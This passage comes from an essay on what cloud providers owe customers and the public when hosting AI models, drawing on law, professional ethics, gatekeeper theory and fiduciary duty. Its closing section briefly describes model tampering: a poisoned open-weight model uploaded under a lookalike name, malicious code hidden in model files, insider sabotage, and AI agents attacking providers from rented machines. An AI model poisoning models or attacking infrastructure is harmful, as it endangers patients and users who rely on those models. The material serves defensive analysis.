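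|---|---|---|
| Secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which leaves allergies out of notes | Causes the harm | Stop, and remedy the harm |
| Suspects tampering, keeps running the model and tells nobody | Linked at first, then probably contributes | Stop contributing, help with the remedy, press the customer to act |
| Rents machines to the customer with no sign of trouble | Directly linked if harm follows | Use its leverage once it learns of the problem |

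The middle row, contribution, is the least certain. The OECD counts only substantial contributions, and does not specify how long a company linked to a harm can do nothing before it is contributing to it. John Ruggie, who drafted the UN principles, later described a continuum between contribution and linkage, on which a company's place depends on how far it enabled the harm, what it knew or should have known, and how well it tried to prevent it. A company that provides a managed service will usually be nearer to contribution than one that only rents out machines, because it runs the model itself and has more chance to notice a problem.

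Cloud companies have unusual leverage. The OECD suggests that a supplier can restrict services an AI system needs to run, and gives "running servers" as an example. But it treats ending the relationship as a last resort, and tells companies to consider the harm that leaving would do. It also recommends concentrating investigations on "control points", where a few companies deal with many others. Its examples are chip manufacturers, foundation models and very large online platforms. It doesn't list cloud companies, though the description fits the largest of them well.

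The guidance is voluntary. National offices can hear complaints that a company has ignored the OECD's standards, but they cannot fine it. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from a network of civil society groups, criticises the final text for failing to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. This omission leaves cloud companies largely free to decide which customers are risky enough to investigate.

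### Should infrastructure be neutral?

Many people think that infrastructure companies should serve everyone and leave judgements about customers to the courts. If a cloud company can stop serving a model it thinks is harmful, it can also stop serving a newspaper or a political party. The law has also long protected hosts from liability for user content, because they carry too much material to review. Church (2026) argues in *EU – The end of the hosting defence as we know it* that the EU's top court has now largely removed this protection.

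The worry about political control is a good reason to stop providers from judging their customers' purposes, but it has little to do with tampering. A cloud company that warns of a suspicious sign-in is helping the customer against an intruder, and it would send the same warning to a newspaper, a hospital or a casino. A provider that swaps models or falsifies logs cannot defend itself by claiming neutrality, because it has itself interfered with the customer's system.

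### Can a provider know enough?

A provider that rents out raw machines doesn't know what most of the files on them do, and customers pay partly for that privacy. The usage data that Heim and colleagues want providers to record wouldn't reveal whether someone had changed a model to leave out allergies. Providers also have a harder time finding out what customers are doing when they use finished models than when they train new ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training checks usually concern large, identifiable customers with long jobs, while checks on use must cover huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

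This is a convincing objection to making providers guarantee their customers' models, but a provider should still pass on what it already knows, which is all the customer needs in the test case. It is harder to decide how much a provider should try to find out. If duties begin only with knowledge, a provider can avoid them by deleting its logs. The UN principles address this with an expectation that companies look for risks, starting where serious harm is most likely. The OECD suggests a short questionnaire for every system, with closer investigation only when the answers are worrying.

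Automation makes it less expensive for platforms to monitor their users. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that, given this lower cost and the money platforms make from bad actors, there is no economic justification for broadly shielding platforms from liability. Their argument applies better to managed services and model hubs than to basic server rental, where providers can monitor less without opening customers' files.

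### Would another firm do it anyway?

The dangerous customer from the earlier example brings in $500,000 a year in profit and does $1 million of expected harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would accept this customer if the first provider refused. By refusing, the first provider would give up $500,000 to prevent only $100,000 of expected harm. If only consequences count, refusing looks like a poor way to help people.

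The contribution argument gives a different answer, because it concerns what the provider itself does. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the robbers could have hired someone else. Even if only consequences matter, refusing a customer makes a difference when all providers follow the same rule, since the customer then has nowhere to go. The objection therefore supports binding every provider to rules on dangerous customers more than it supports the conclusion that no provider has a duty. This reply is weaker for open-weight models, since anyone who has downloaded one can run it on their own hardware. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that capable open-weight models make controls on cloud companies partly obsolete.

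None of this excuses a provider that keeps quiet about tampering. Its rivals don't have the log, so the customer probably won't hear about it from anyone else.

### Who gave providers the authority?

Police need legal powers to search people, and courts review what they do, but a cloud company has no such mandate. Its staff may be wrong, and a customer may have no way to appeal. A search of the hospital company's files could also expose patients' records to people with no right to see them.

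People don't need public authority to warn someone of a danger or to stop taking part in a wrong. A landlord who sees a broken window can call the tenant, but that doesn't give the landlord a right to read the tenant's letters. Similarly, a provider may give warnings, but it needs a clear basis in law or in the contract for searches and reports to the police, because these interfere with customers and third parties. Shutdowns fall in between, because the provider is withdrawing its own machines but people may depend on them.

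### What do managers owe shareholders?

One objection is that even if these duties are real, meeting them costs money that belongs to shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman made the classic version of this argument in a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. Friedman argued that a manager works for the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". A manager who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money on a public goal. In effect, the manager is imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it. Friedman thought these were jobs for elected governments, and that managers had no mandate to do them and usually lacked the expertise.

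Friedman would presumably say the same of a cloud company that spent an extra $100 million on firmware security to protect strangers. His argument doesn't apply to security spending that pays for itself by keeping customers, though he disliked hearing managers call such spending social responsibility.

Friedman's essay allows companies less than people sometimes assume, because he required them to compete "without deception or fraud". That rules out charging for one model and running another. It may also rule out advertising threat detection and then hiding what the detectors found.

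A deeper problem with treating managers as agents is that an agent can't acquire permission to do something the owner isn't allowed to do. If one person owned the machines and had good reason to think they were running a sabotaged medical model, that person would have to say something, and hiring a manager wouldn't change this. This argument works when the provider contributes to harm, but it gives weaker support to a duty to prevent harms the provider has no part in, because the owner might reasonably regard preventing them as charity.

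Owners may also want more than money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare, which can include concern for other people. They point out that avoiding a harm often costs a company much less than repairing it later would cost shareholders. This is a reason to reject the answer Friedman would give, that shareholders can donate their dividends instead. A $200 warning from the cloud company would help the patients more than any donation from its shareholders could.

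Friedman's worry about democracy is harder to answer. It is a good reason for legislatures rather than managers to decide on expensive public duties. But that reason holds only if a government can make the rules, and a hospital may depend on machines in a country whose government doesn't answer to the hospital's patients.

### What Delaware law permits and requires

Managers sometimes suggest that the law forces them to put profit first. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide much of what directors owe shareholders. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have long been Delaware corporations, while Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State.

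Delaware's business judgment rule gives directors a lot of freedom. Courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest, a court won't ask whether the decision was wise. A board can therefore pay for more security than strictly necessary, or turn away a lucrative customer, if it honestly thinks this will help the company in the long run. But in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against directors of Craigslist who had defended an anti-takeover measure as a way to preserve the site's community mission, with no real link to shareholder value. A cloud company could easily show such a link by pointing to its customers' fear of breaches.

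The law requires much less of directors than it permits. They may not knowingly have the company break the law, even for profit. They also have a duty of oversight, named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. To prove a breach, according to *Board Oversight in 2020* by NACD, the American association of company directors, a shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors either "utterly failed" to set up a board-level reporting system or "consciously failed" to monitor the one they had.

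The leading modern case on directors' duty of oversight is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria, and a shareholder sued the company's directors. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, even though the company made only food. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the failure as one of monitoring "mission critical" issues.

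Such claims became somewhat easier to bring after that. Sidley's *Board's Good-Faith Oversight of "Mission Critical" Risks Insulates Directors from "Caremark" Claim* (2022) counts five that survived motions to dismiss within three years, though such claims had rarely survived before. But a board that sets up a reasonable system and monitors it in good faith is still safe, even if the system fails. Gibson Dunn (2019), a law firm that defends companies, thought *Marchand*'s "extreme facts" would not apply to most mature corporations.

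Security is surely mission critical for a cloud company, so a board that never discussed it would be taking a legal risk. A board that receives quarterly security reports has probably done enough, even if one hospital's model is compromised. The closest precedent involves SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers used to reach thousands of its customers in 2020. A Delaware court dismissed the oversight claim against its directors in 2022. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such companies, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors acted in bad faith, and they hadn't alleged that the company's weak security broke any law.

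If no statute or contract requires warnings, a cloud company's board may order staff to warn every customer whose model shows signs of tampering, or it may decide, after an informed discussion, that warnings are too much trouble. The business judgment rule will normally protect either decision. Even a successful *Caremark* claim wouldn't help the patients directly, because shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and the company receives the damages. A law that required warnings would change the directors' position, because they would be knowingly breaking the law if they decided not to give them.

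### Which duties have good support

The best-supported duties concern the provider's own conduct and knowledge. A provider should not secretly alter or replace a model, disable a safeguard or falsify a record. It should deliver the security it advertises and promptly tell a customer about credible signs of tampering. The burden of these duties is small compared with the harm they prevent, they don't require anyone to judge the customer's purposes, and even Friedman's rule against deception covers most of them. If the customer ignores the warning and patients are in serious danger, the contribution argument becomes a strong reason to stop running the model, while giving the hospitals as much notice as the danger allows.

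The case for a duty to actively look for problems is weaker. The capacity argument and the UN principles support checks on high-risk customers, but the value of these checks depends on what providers can see and whether their rivals do the same. Laws that bind all providers are better justified here than moral demands on one company.

The arguments don't support a general duty to read customers' files, to guarantee that their models are safe, or to decide which lawful uses of AI are good for society. A provider usually doesn't know enough to guarantee safety and lacks the authority to do the other two.

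The public's dependence on cloud providers gives some support to duties of reliable service, fair notice before a cut-off and perhaps equal terms for rival developers. It gives little support to structural duties, such as separating cloud providers from their AI laboratories. Arguments for separation need to rest on competition or on conflicts of interest, such as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

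## What do the ethics of engineers, auditors, banks and fiduciaries suggest?

If a cloud company has a duty to warn customers about tampering, a specific person has to give the warning, and something has to happen if that person stays silent. Engineers, auditors, bankers and trustees have had longer to work out such details. They all have power over people who can't easily check their work, and each group has rules about how to use that power.

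### Engineers

The *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, from the American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". It also requires them to act as faithful agents of their employers and clients, and to keep their secrets. "Paramount" means that public safety comes first when these duties conflict.

If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineer must tell the authorities and withdraw from the project. Other engineering societies have similar rules. NSPE compared their codes and found that all but a handful address disclosing concerns to authorities.

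Suppose a security engineer at the cloud company wants to warn the hospital company about the suspicious sign-in, and a manager refuses because false alarms annoy customers. Under the NSPE code, the engineer would have to object to the manager's decision and, since patients could die, probably tell somebody outside the company. It's much less clear whom to tell, because a structural engineer can call the city's building department, but no equivalent office inspects the models that hospitals use.

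The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, has a code that fits the case better. ACM's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) also treats the public good as paramount, and several of its clauses apply to a cloud company:

- Professionals must report signs of risks that might cause harm. If their leaders don't act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but only after a careful assessment, because misguided reports also do harm.
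- They should make sure that people affected by a data breach get timely and clear notice.
- They shouldn't enter someone else's system or data unless they reasonably believe they have authorization, or have a "compelling belief" that doing so serves the public good.
- Leaders whose systems become part of society's infrastructure have an added responsibility to look after them, which includes policies for fair access.

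These clauses support a warning and discourage searching the customer's files, as do the moral arguments. The code is less definite about what a host should do with malicious customers. One of its case studies describes a fictional web host that refuses to remove criminals' software, and concludes that the role of computing professionals in disrupting such services "is not settled".

### What gives an engineer's code its force

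In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had replaced single long rods with pairs of shorter ones, which doubled the load on a connection, and the engineers had approved the drawings without checking the change. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and the engineer whose seal was on the drawings. The seal showed who was responsible, and licensing gave the state a way to penalise them. Licensing also helps engineers who refuse to approve something, because a builder who needs a sealed drawing can replace them only with another licensed engineer.

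Cloud engineers mostly work without licences. American states generally exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products from licensing, and the examiners dropped the national licensing exam in software engineering in 2019, after it had attracted only 81 candidates since 2013. ACM can take action against members who break its code, but nobody needs to belong to ACM to run a data centre. NSPE says its code applies to people rather than companies, on the grounds that "real persons" set company policy. That is a good answer to a manager who blames "the company", but the company can still give the job to somebody who hasn't accepted the code.

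Reading a code may not change people's decisions much either. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical scenarios, and told some of them to consider the ACM code. They found no effect on the participants' decisions. People may act differently when the stakes are real, but the result is a reason to look for something stronger than a published code.

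### Can a cloud engineer safely refuse or report?

American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. Courts make an exception when a dismissal violates public policy, and in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980) the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes be a source of that policy. But the doctor who brought the case lost, because the court thought her refusal to continue work on a drug that contained saccharin rested on her own medical judgment rather than on a clear public rule. A cloud engineer who relied on the ACM code's broad language would probably have the same problem.

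Whistleblower laws give clearer protection, but to fewer people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the largest models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or some of their colleagues. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The act doesn't protect an engineer at a company that only rents out machines. Google also trains large models, so some of its staff may qualify, but a tampered model at one hospital supplier would be unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk.

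California's general whistleblower law protects workers in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. It offers little protection to a worker who reports a manager for refusing to send a warning that no law requires. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill introduced in May 2025, proposed to fill this gap by also protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities or a failure to respond to serious public dangers.

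Cloud engineers in the European Union have better protection. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees and contractors who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the security of networks and information systems. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. But an engineer still has to connect the danger to a legal rule.

### Pressure to ship

Staff are more likely to find that careful work delays a product and earns no reward than to face a choice between their job and a patient's life. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs about their use of generative AI. The managers mostly saw themselves as following standards set by their superiors, although other staff often assume that product managers decide whether a product is safe to release.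 Some managers assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics.

One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to responsible use, and 77% named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. Respondents were much more likely to have taken precautions that require few resources than ones that require many. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, while 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had tested one by attacking it.

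The researchers compared practices across workplaces, controlling for industry and company size. Where leaders were committed, the odds of each practice were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high. Clear incentives were associated with more audits and testing for bias, but had no statistically significant link with protecting privacy, which people can do by themselves. Workplaces with a company policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice fourteen times more likely, but that confuses odds with probability. If a hypothetical 5% of workplaces without a policy did such testing, the ratio would imply that about 43% of those with one did, a little under nine times the share.

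These are correlations from self-reported data, so companies that already cared about safety may have had both the policies and the tests. Google funded the study, and few of the participants are likely to have run cloud infrastructure. Still, the pressures are easy to recognise in a managed model service, where somebody has to decide whether to delay a faster version until engineers have checked that its answers still match the original model's. A promotion system that counts only releases gives that person a reason not to wait, even if an ethics code supports the delay.

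### When should an intermediary answer for someone else's wrong?

Another approach is to make the company pay for wrongs that it could have stopped. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the standard account of this strategy. A third-party gatekeeper is a private party who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can block a fraudulent share sale by refusing to approve the accounts. (The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the word "gatekeeper" for certain very large platforms, which is a different idea.)

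Making such a party liable is a good idea only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
- The gatekeeper's private incentives to stop it are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could deal with.
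- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Whether a cloud provider satisfies the deterrence condition depends on the customer. Penalties don't deter a criminal gang that rents machines under a false name from another country. They work much better on the hospital company, which has an address and assets, so the law can usually make it pay if it carelessly leaves its model open to intruders. If the provider itself secretly swaps a model, it is the wrongdoer, and ordinary liability is enough.

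The condition on private incentives is also partly met. Cloud companies already work hard to prevent breaches that would drive customers away, but they have much less reason to refuse a profitable customer who harms strangers. Courts and legislatures once assumed that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily, but Spier and Van Loo dispute this.

The test of reliable prevention is harder to meet. Kraakman (1998) wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that gatekeeping against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can get around honest gatekeepers. Someone who wants to train one of the world's largest models needs an enormous number of chips, and few companies can supply them. But someone who wants to run a small downloaded model can go to another cloud company or buy a machine. A provider is therefore a fairly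 reliable gatekeeper for the largest training jobs but a poor one for small models.

The provider's main tool is also crude. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) notes that a compute provider may be able to remove a model from use, while only the developer can restrict particular features. If a hospital's assistant gives bad advice about one drug, its developer can block questions about that drug, but the company that rents out the machines can only stop the whole assistant.

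Detection at a reasonable cost is the hardest, partly because of privacy law. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) warns that a provider that runs AI models for customers and monitors their use might have to treat large amounts of data as "special category" data, which gets extra protection in Europe. The hospital's requests would qualify because they contain health records.

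Liability can also discourage monitoring. In a hypothetical case, a provider's customers cause ten incidents a year, each costing $1 million, and the provider pays for every incident that a court connects to its machines. If it doesn't monitor, courts connect 10% of the incidents and it expects to pay $1 million a year. Monitoring would prevent four incidents, but the records would let courts connect three of the other six, raising the provider's expected bill to $3 million.

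Kraakman's survey describes the same trap for employers who monitor their staff, and some ways out of it. One is a negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable steps. With the same numbers, the provider would expect to pay $1 million if it didn't monitor and nothing if it did, so it would be willing to spend up to $1 million on monitoring. But a court has to decide what counts as reasonable. The law can also stop people from using the results of a company's own checks against it.

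Early internet companies could take on more legal responsibility by screening what their users wrote. Zittrain describes how CompuServe won a defamation case in 1991 because a court considered it a passive distributor of other people's writing. In 1995 a court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it screened users' messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive as a result. Congress overrode that decision a year later.

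A provider that passes some of these tests doesn't have to do everything a gatekeeper could do. Zittrain explains that Kraakman separated three gatekeeper roles. Whistleblowers alert the authorities, bouncers turn away people who fail a simple test, and chaperones watch and influence a client through a close, continuing relationship. A company that rents out raw machines could be a bouncer, and could report what it happens to discover, but it knows too little to be a chaperone. A managed service could do more, because it runs the model and handles every request.

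In other industries, governments already make large companies police the businesses they deal with. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes rules that require these companies to write inspection rights into their contracts and punish businesses that break the law. This helps regulators with few resources, but Van Loo warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

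### Auditors, and who pays for the check

Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit them. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists this dependence among the well-known flaws of gatekeeping. Gatekeepers may also try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and when several work on one deal, they may leave gaps between them.

The energy company Enron is the classic example. It hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep it, though they knew its accounting was aggressive, and one of them noted afterwards that the fees could reach $100 million a year. When Carl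 Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron work.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had no good reason to risk its reputation for them. But the career of the partner who ran the Enron account depended on that one client. A cloud company could have the same problem. It might lose very little by reporting a $50 million customer, while the salesperson who manages that customer would lose most of a year's commission.

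Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. Lead partners have to rotate off a client after five years. A new public board inspects audit firms, which had previously reviewed one another. Companies still pay their own auditors, however. In 2024 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately look for risky audits.

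An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about payment. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) gave a random group of plants auditors they hadn't chosen. A central fund paid these auditors fixed fees, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the rechecking together, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

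A cloud company that checked its own customers would have a greater conflict of interest than Arthur Andersen had as Enron's auditor. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, thousands of times what Enron paid Andersen each year, and Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI.

Cloud companies also hire their own auditors. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a provider's security and related controls. The provider chooses and pays the firm, so the lesson from Gujarat applies here too, and customers can place more trust in an examiner that someone else has picked.

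It also has to be possible to hold gatekeepers responsible for bad checks. Shapira (2024) argues in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that courts should rethink the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, which prevents one wrongdoer from suing another. If managers commit fraud, a court may treat it as the company's own wrong and so block the company's claim against a careless gatekeeper. Shapira also wants shareholders to have access to documents about the gatekeeper's work.

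Cloud providers differ from auditors because they don't publish opinions on their customers' models. Investors rely on an auditor's opinion when they buy shares, but a hospital using one of those models has no such opinion from the cloud provider to rely on. A provider that began to certify that models were intact would take on something like an auditor's duties.

### Banks

Criminals need banks to move their money, and governments have used this to make banks look for crime. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act and similar laws elsewhere, a bank has four main duties:

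1. Identify customers and, for many companies, the people who own them.
2. Monitor accounts for transactions that don't fit what the bank knows about the customer.
3. Report suspicious activity to the government, in the United States usually within 30 days of detecting it.
4. Avoid tipping off the customer about the report.

American law protects banks from civil lawsuits over these reports. Heim and colleagues cite the international standards for such rules as a precedent for using private companies as regulatory intermediaries. Some governments have considered similar "know your customer" checks for compute.

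American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. When the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018, the median bank said law enforcement followed up on about 4% of its reports. The banks had an interest in making the rules look wasteful, and a report can be useful even if no one contacts the bank about it. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that more than 72% of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used the banks' reports in investigations.

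That office also examined compliance costs at 11 banks. They were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Similar rules for compute would probably also be hardest on small cloud companies, which could strengthen the hyperscalers.

It's much harder to say whether the system reduces crime. Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances, and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal money recovered. His estimates depend on very rough guesses about how much money criminals make, and they leave out crimes that people didn't commit because the money would have been too hard to launder. Even so, a government that copied these rules for compute could not assume they would work.

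Too many reports can make a reporting system less useful. In a 2011 paper on "crying wolf", the economist Előd Takáts modelled a bank that faces a large fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal. The bank responds by reporting almost everything. Investigators can't read all the reports, so the serious cases are hidden among harmless ones. Raising the fine therefore makes the reports less informative. Cloud companies would have the same incentive to over-report if the law punished them for every missed signal but never for a useless report.

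Rules without inspection can instead lead to too little monitoring. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in US penalties. According to prosecutors, it did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume for more than six years, while its executives kept budgets flat. Monitoring cost the bank money every year, and the penalty came much later.

The ban on tipping off is a poor fit for tampering. Banks keep quiet because the customer may be the criminal, but the hospital company is probably the victim. A secret report to the government would leave its altered model running. A provider should therefore warn a customer who seems to be under attack. Secret reporting makes sense only when the customer seems to be the attacker. The evidence won't always show whether the customer is the victim or the attacker, especially if the change came from an employee's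 account.

### Fiduciaries

Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to put someone else's interests before their own within a relationship of trust. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect personal data online as "information fiduciaries". Patients tell doctors their secrets and can't judge how well doctors use them, so doctors have duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argued that people depend on large online companies in a similar way, because the companies know a lot about their users, who know very little about them.

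The duties would be narrower than a doctor's, and companies could still make money from advertising. But Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain argued that a map service, for example, shouldn't send drivers on a worse route because a pancake restaurant paid to have them pass by.

Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known critique in 2019. They argued that a company can't be loyal to its users if it makes money by exploiting their attention and data, especially when its directors also have duties to shareholders. In their view, a duty of loyalty that forbids only obvious betrayals won't change much, while a broader one conflicts with the whole business, and it isn't clear who would enforce it for billions of users. They also worried that the flattering label "fiduciaries" would draw attention away from structural remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies.

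Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law, so they would have to put a statutory duty of loyalty to users ahead of profit. That answers the objection about shareholders' legal rights, but the company would still earn more by finding ways around the statute. This conflict is milder for cloud companies than for social networks, because cloud customers pay the companies directly. Khan and Pozen's worry about structural remedies applies more strongly to cloud companies, since one that calls itself a trusted steward of its rivals' models can use that claim to argue against separating its cloud business from its AI laboratory.

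Balkin wanted different duties for different kinds of internet companies. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argued that basic internet services should consider only whether a transaction is legal, and that the government should forbid them to discriminate. A cloud provider that only rents out machines is more like those services than like a social network that studies its users.

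Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies fiduciary theory to AI assistants that people use over long periods. The developer has discretion over things that matter a great deal to the user, the user can't adequately protect those interests alone, and the user comes to rely on the developer over time. These features alone don't make the developer a fiduciary, since employers also have discretion over their workers' lives without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest. Lange argues that a developer can do this by designing the assistant to appear attentive and concerned, even if the terms of service disclaim any such undertaking.

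Four duties follow, and each has a counterpart in the hospital case:

- Loyalty requires the company not to put its own interests ahead of the user's. A managed service would violate this if it gave hospitals a worse model to save money.
- Care requires competent judgment and an effort to learn what that judgment needs. A company that could detect a pattern of harm and doesn't look has already failed, so deleting the logs would be no defence.
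- Good faith requires the company to use its power for purposes that fit the relationship. It shouldn't revise a medical assistant in ways that defeat what doctors reasonably expect from it.
- Candour requires disclosure of important facts, including later changes to the model.

A fiduciary can break these duties without hurting anyone. In Lange's example, a trustee puts the trust's money into a business she profits from. She has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under such a conflict. The same reasoning would make a secret model swap wrong even if the patients' notes came out just as well.

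Lange writes mainly about developers, but says that when one company develops a system and another deploys it, the duties belong to whoever has the relevant control. A provider that chooses which version of a model its managed service runs might therefore have some of these duties. A company that rents out raw machines probably doesn't, because it promises working hardware and doesn't undertake to look after anyone's interests. Lange's argument is vulnerable to a rival view, which Lange mentions without settling, that fiduciary duties are just default contract terms. If so, either kind of provider could remove them by writing a different contract.

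### To whom would a cloud company be loyal?

A trustee usually knows who the beneficiaries are, but the cloud company in the hospital case could owe loyalty to the hospital company that pays it, the developer whose weights it stores, the doctors who use the assistant or the patients whose notes go through it. These parties often want different things. If the hospital company falsifies its logs after an accident, loyalty to the customer is a reason to keep this secret, while loyalty to patients is a reason to reveal it.

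The customer is the most natural beneficiary, because it has a relationship with the provider and has trusted it with valuable property. But fiduciary law would then protect patients only through exceptions. Lawyers have such an exception under the American Bar Association's model rules, which say a lawyer may reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court went further and held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A cloud company would need a similar exception for serious danger to the public.

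Loyalty to every customer is also difficult when customers compete. If two developers want the last 10,000 chips in a data centre, the provider can't put both first. Equal treatment is a more realistic duty, and it comes from the old law of innkeepers and carriers rather than from fiduciary law.

Fiduciary law is more useful when the provider itself competes with a customer. According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, neutralise it if not, and otherwise stop the activity. Google could eliminate its conflict with Anthropic by separating its cloud business from Google DeepMind. It could try to neutralise the conflict by keeping Anthropic's secrets away from DeepMind's staff and letting an outsider check the barrier. A barrier that outsiders can test may be enough for a safety duty such as guarding a rival's weights. It is less likely to be enough for fair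 access to chips, because senior executives still decide how many each side gets.

### The four models compared

| Model | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe | Who enforces it | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The individual engineer | The public first, then the employer and client | Put safety first, report dangers, withdraw from unsafe work | State licensing boards | Cloud engineers rarely need a licence and have little protection if they refuse |
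| Auditor | The audit firm | Investors | An independent opinion on a company's accounts | A public oversight board, securities regulators and courts | Cloud companies don't publish opinions on their customers' models |
| Bank | The bank | The state | Identify customers, monitor, report and keep quiet | Financial regulators and prosecutors | Providers of raw machines see less, and customers under attack need a warning |
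| Fiduciary | Whoever has undertaken to look after another's interests | A particular beneficiary | Loyalty, care, good faith and candour | The beneficiary, through the courts | Customers, users and patients have conflicting interests |

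## What would a provider have to do to keep models intact?

A cloud company could accept all the duties of an engineer or a trustee and still lose a customer's model to a competent intruder. How much protection a model needs depends on who might attack it and what they want.

### Threats at the provider's layer

Thieves want a copy of the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that at least one of the most capable models of the time had already leaked irreversibly.

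Saboteurs want to change a model's weights without anyone noticing. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how easy this could be. It edited an open-weight model to give a false answer about who first walked on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the real publisher's. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a common benchmark.

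Attackers can also hide code in a model file. Some file formats run that code as soon as someone opens the file, which endangers both the person who downloads it and a hub that opens it automatically. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* describes two critical flaws that the security company Wiz found in Hugging Face's shared systems. Attackers could have exploited them by uploading models that ran malicious code and extracted users' sensitive information.

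Insiders can do harm with the access they already have. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

The newest threat comes from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using software. An agent on a rented machine can attack the provider or its other customers, or use the machine to attack someone else.

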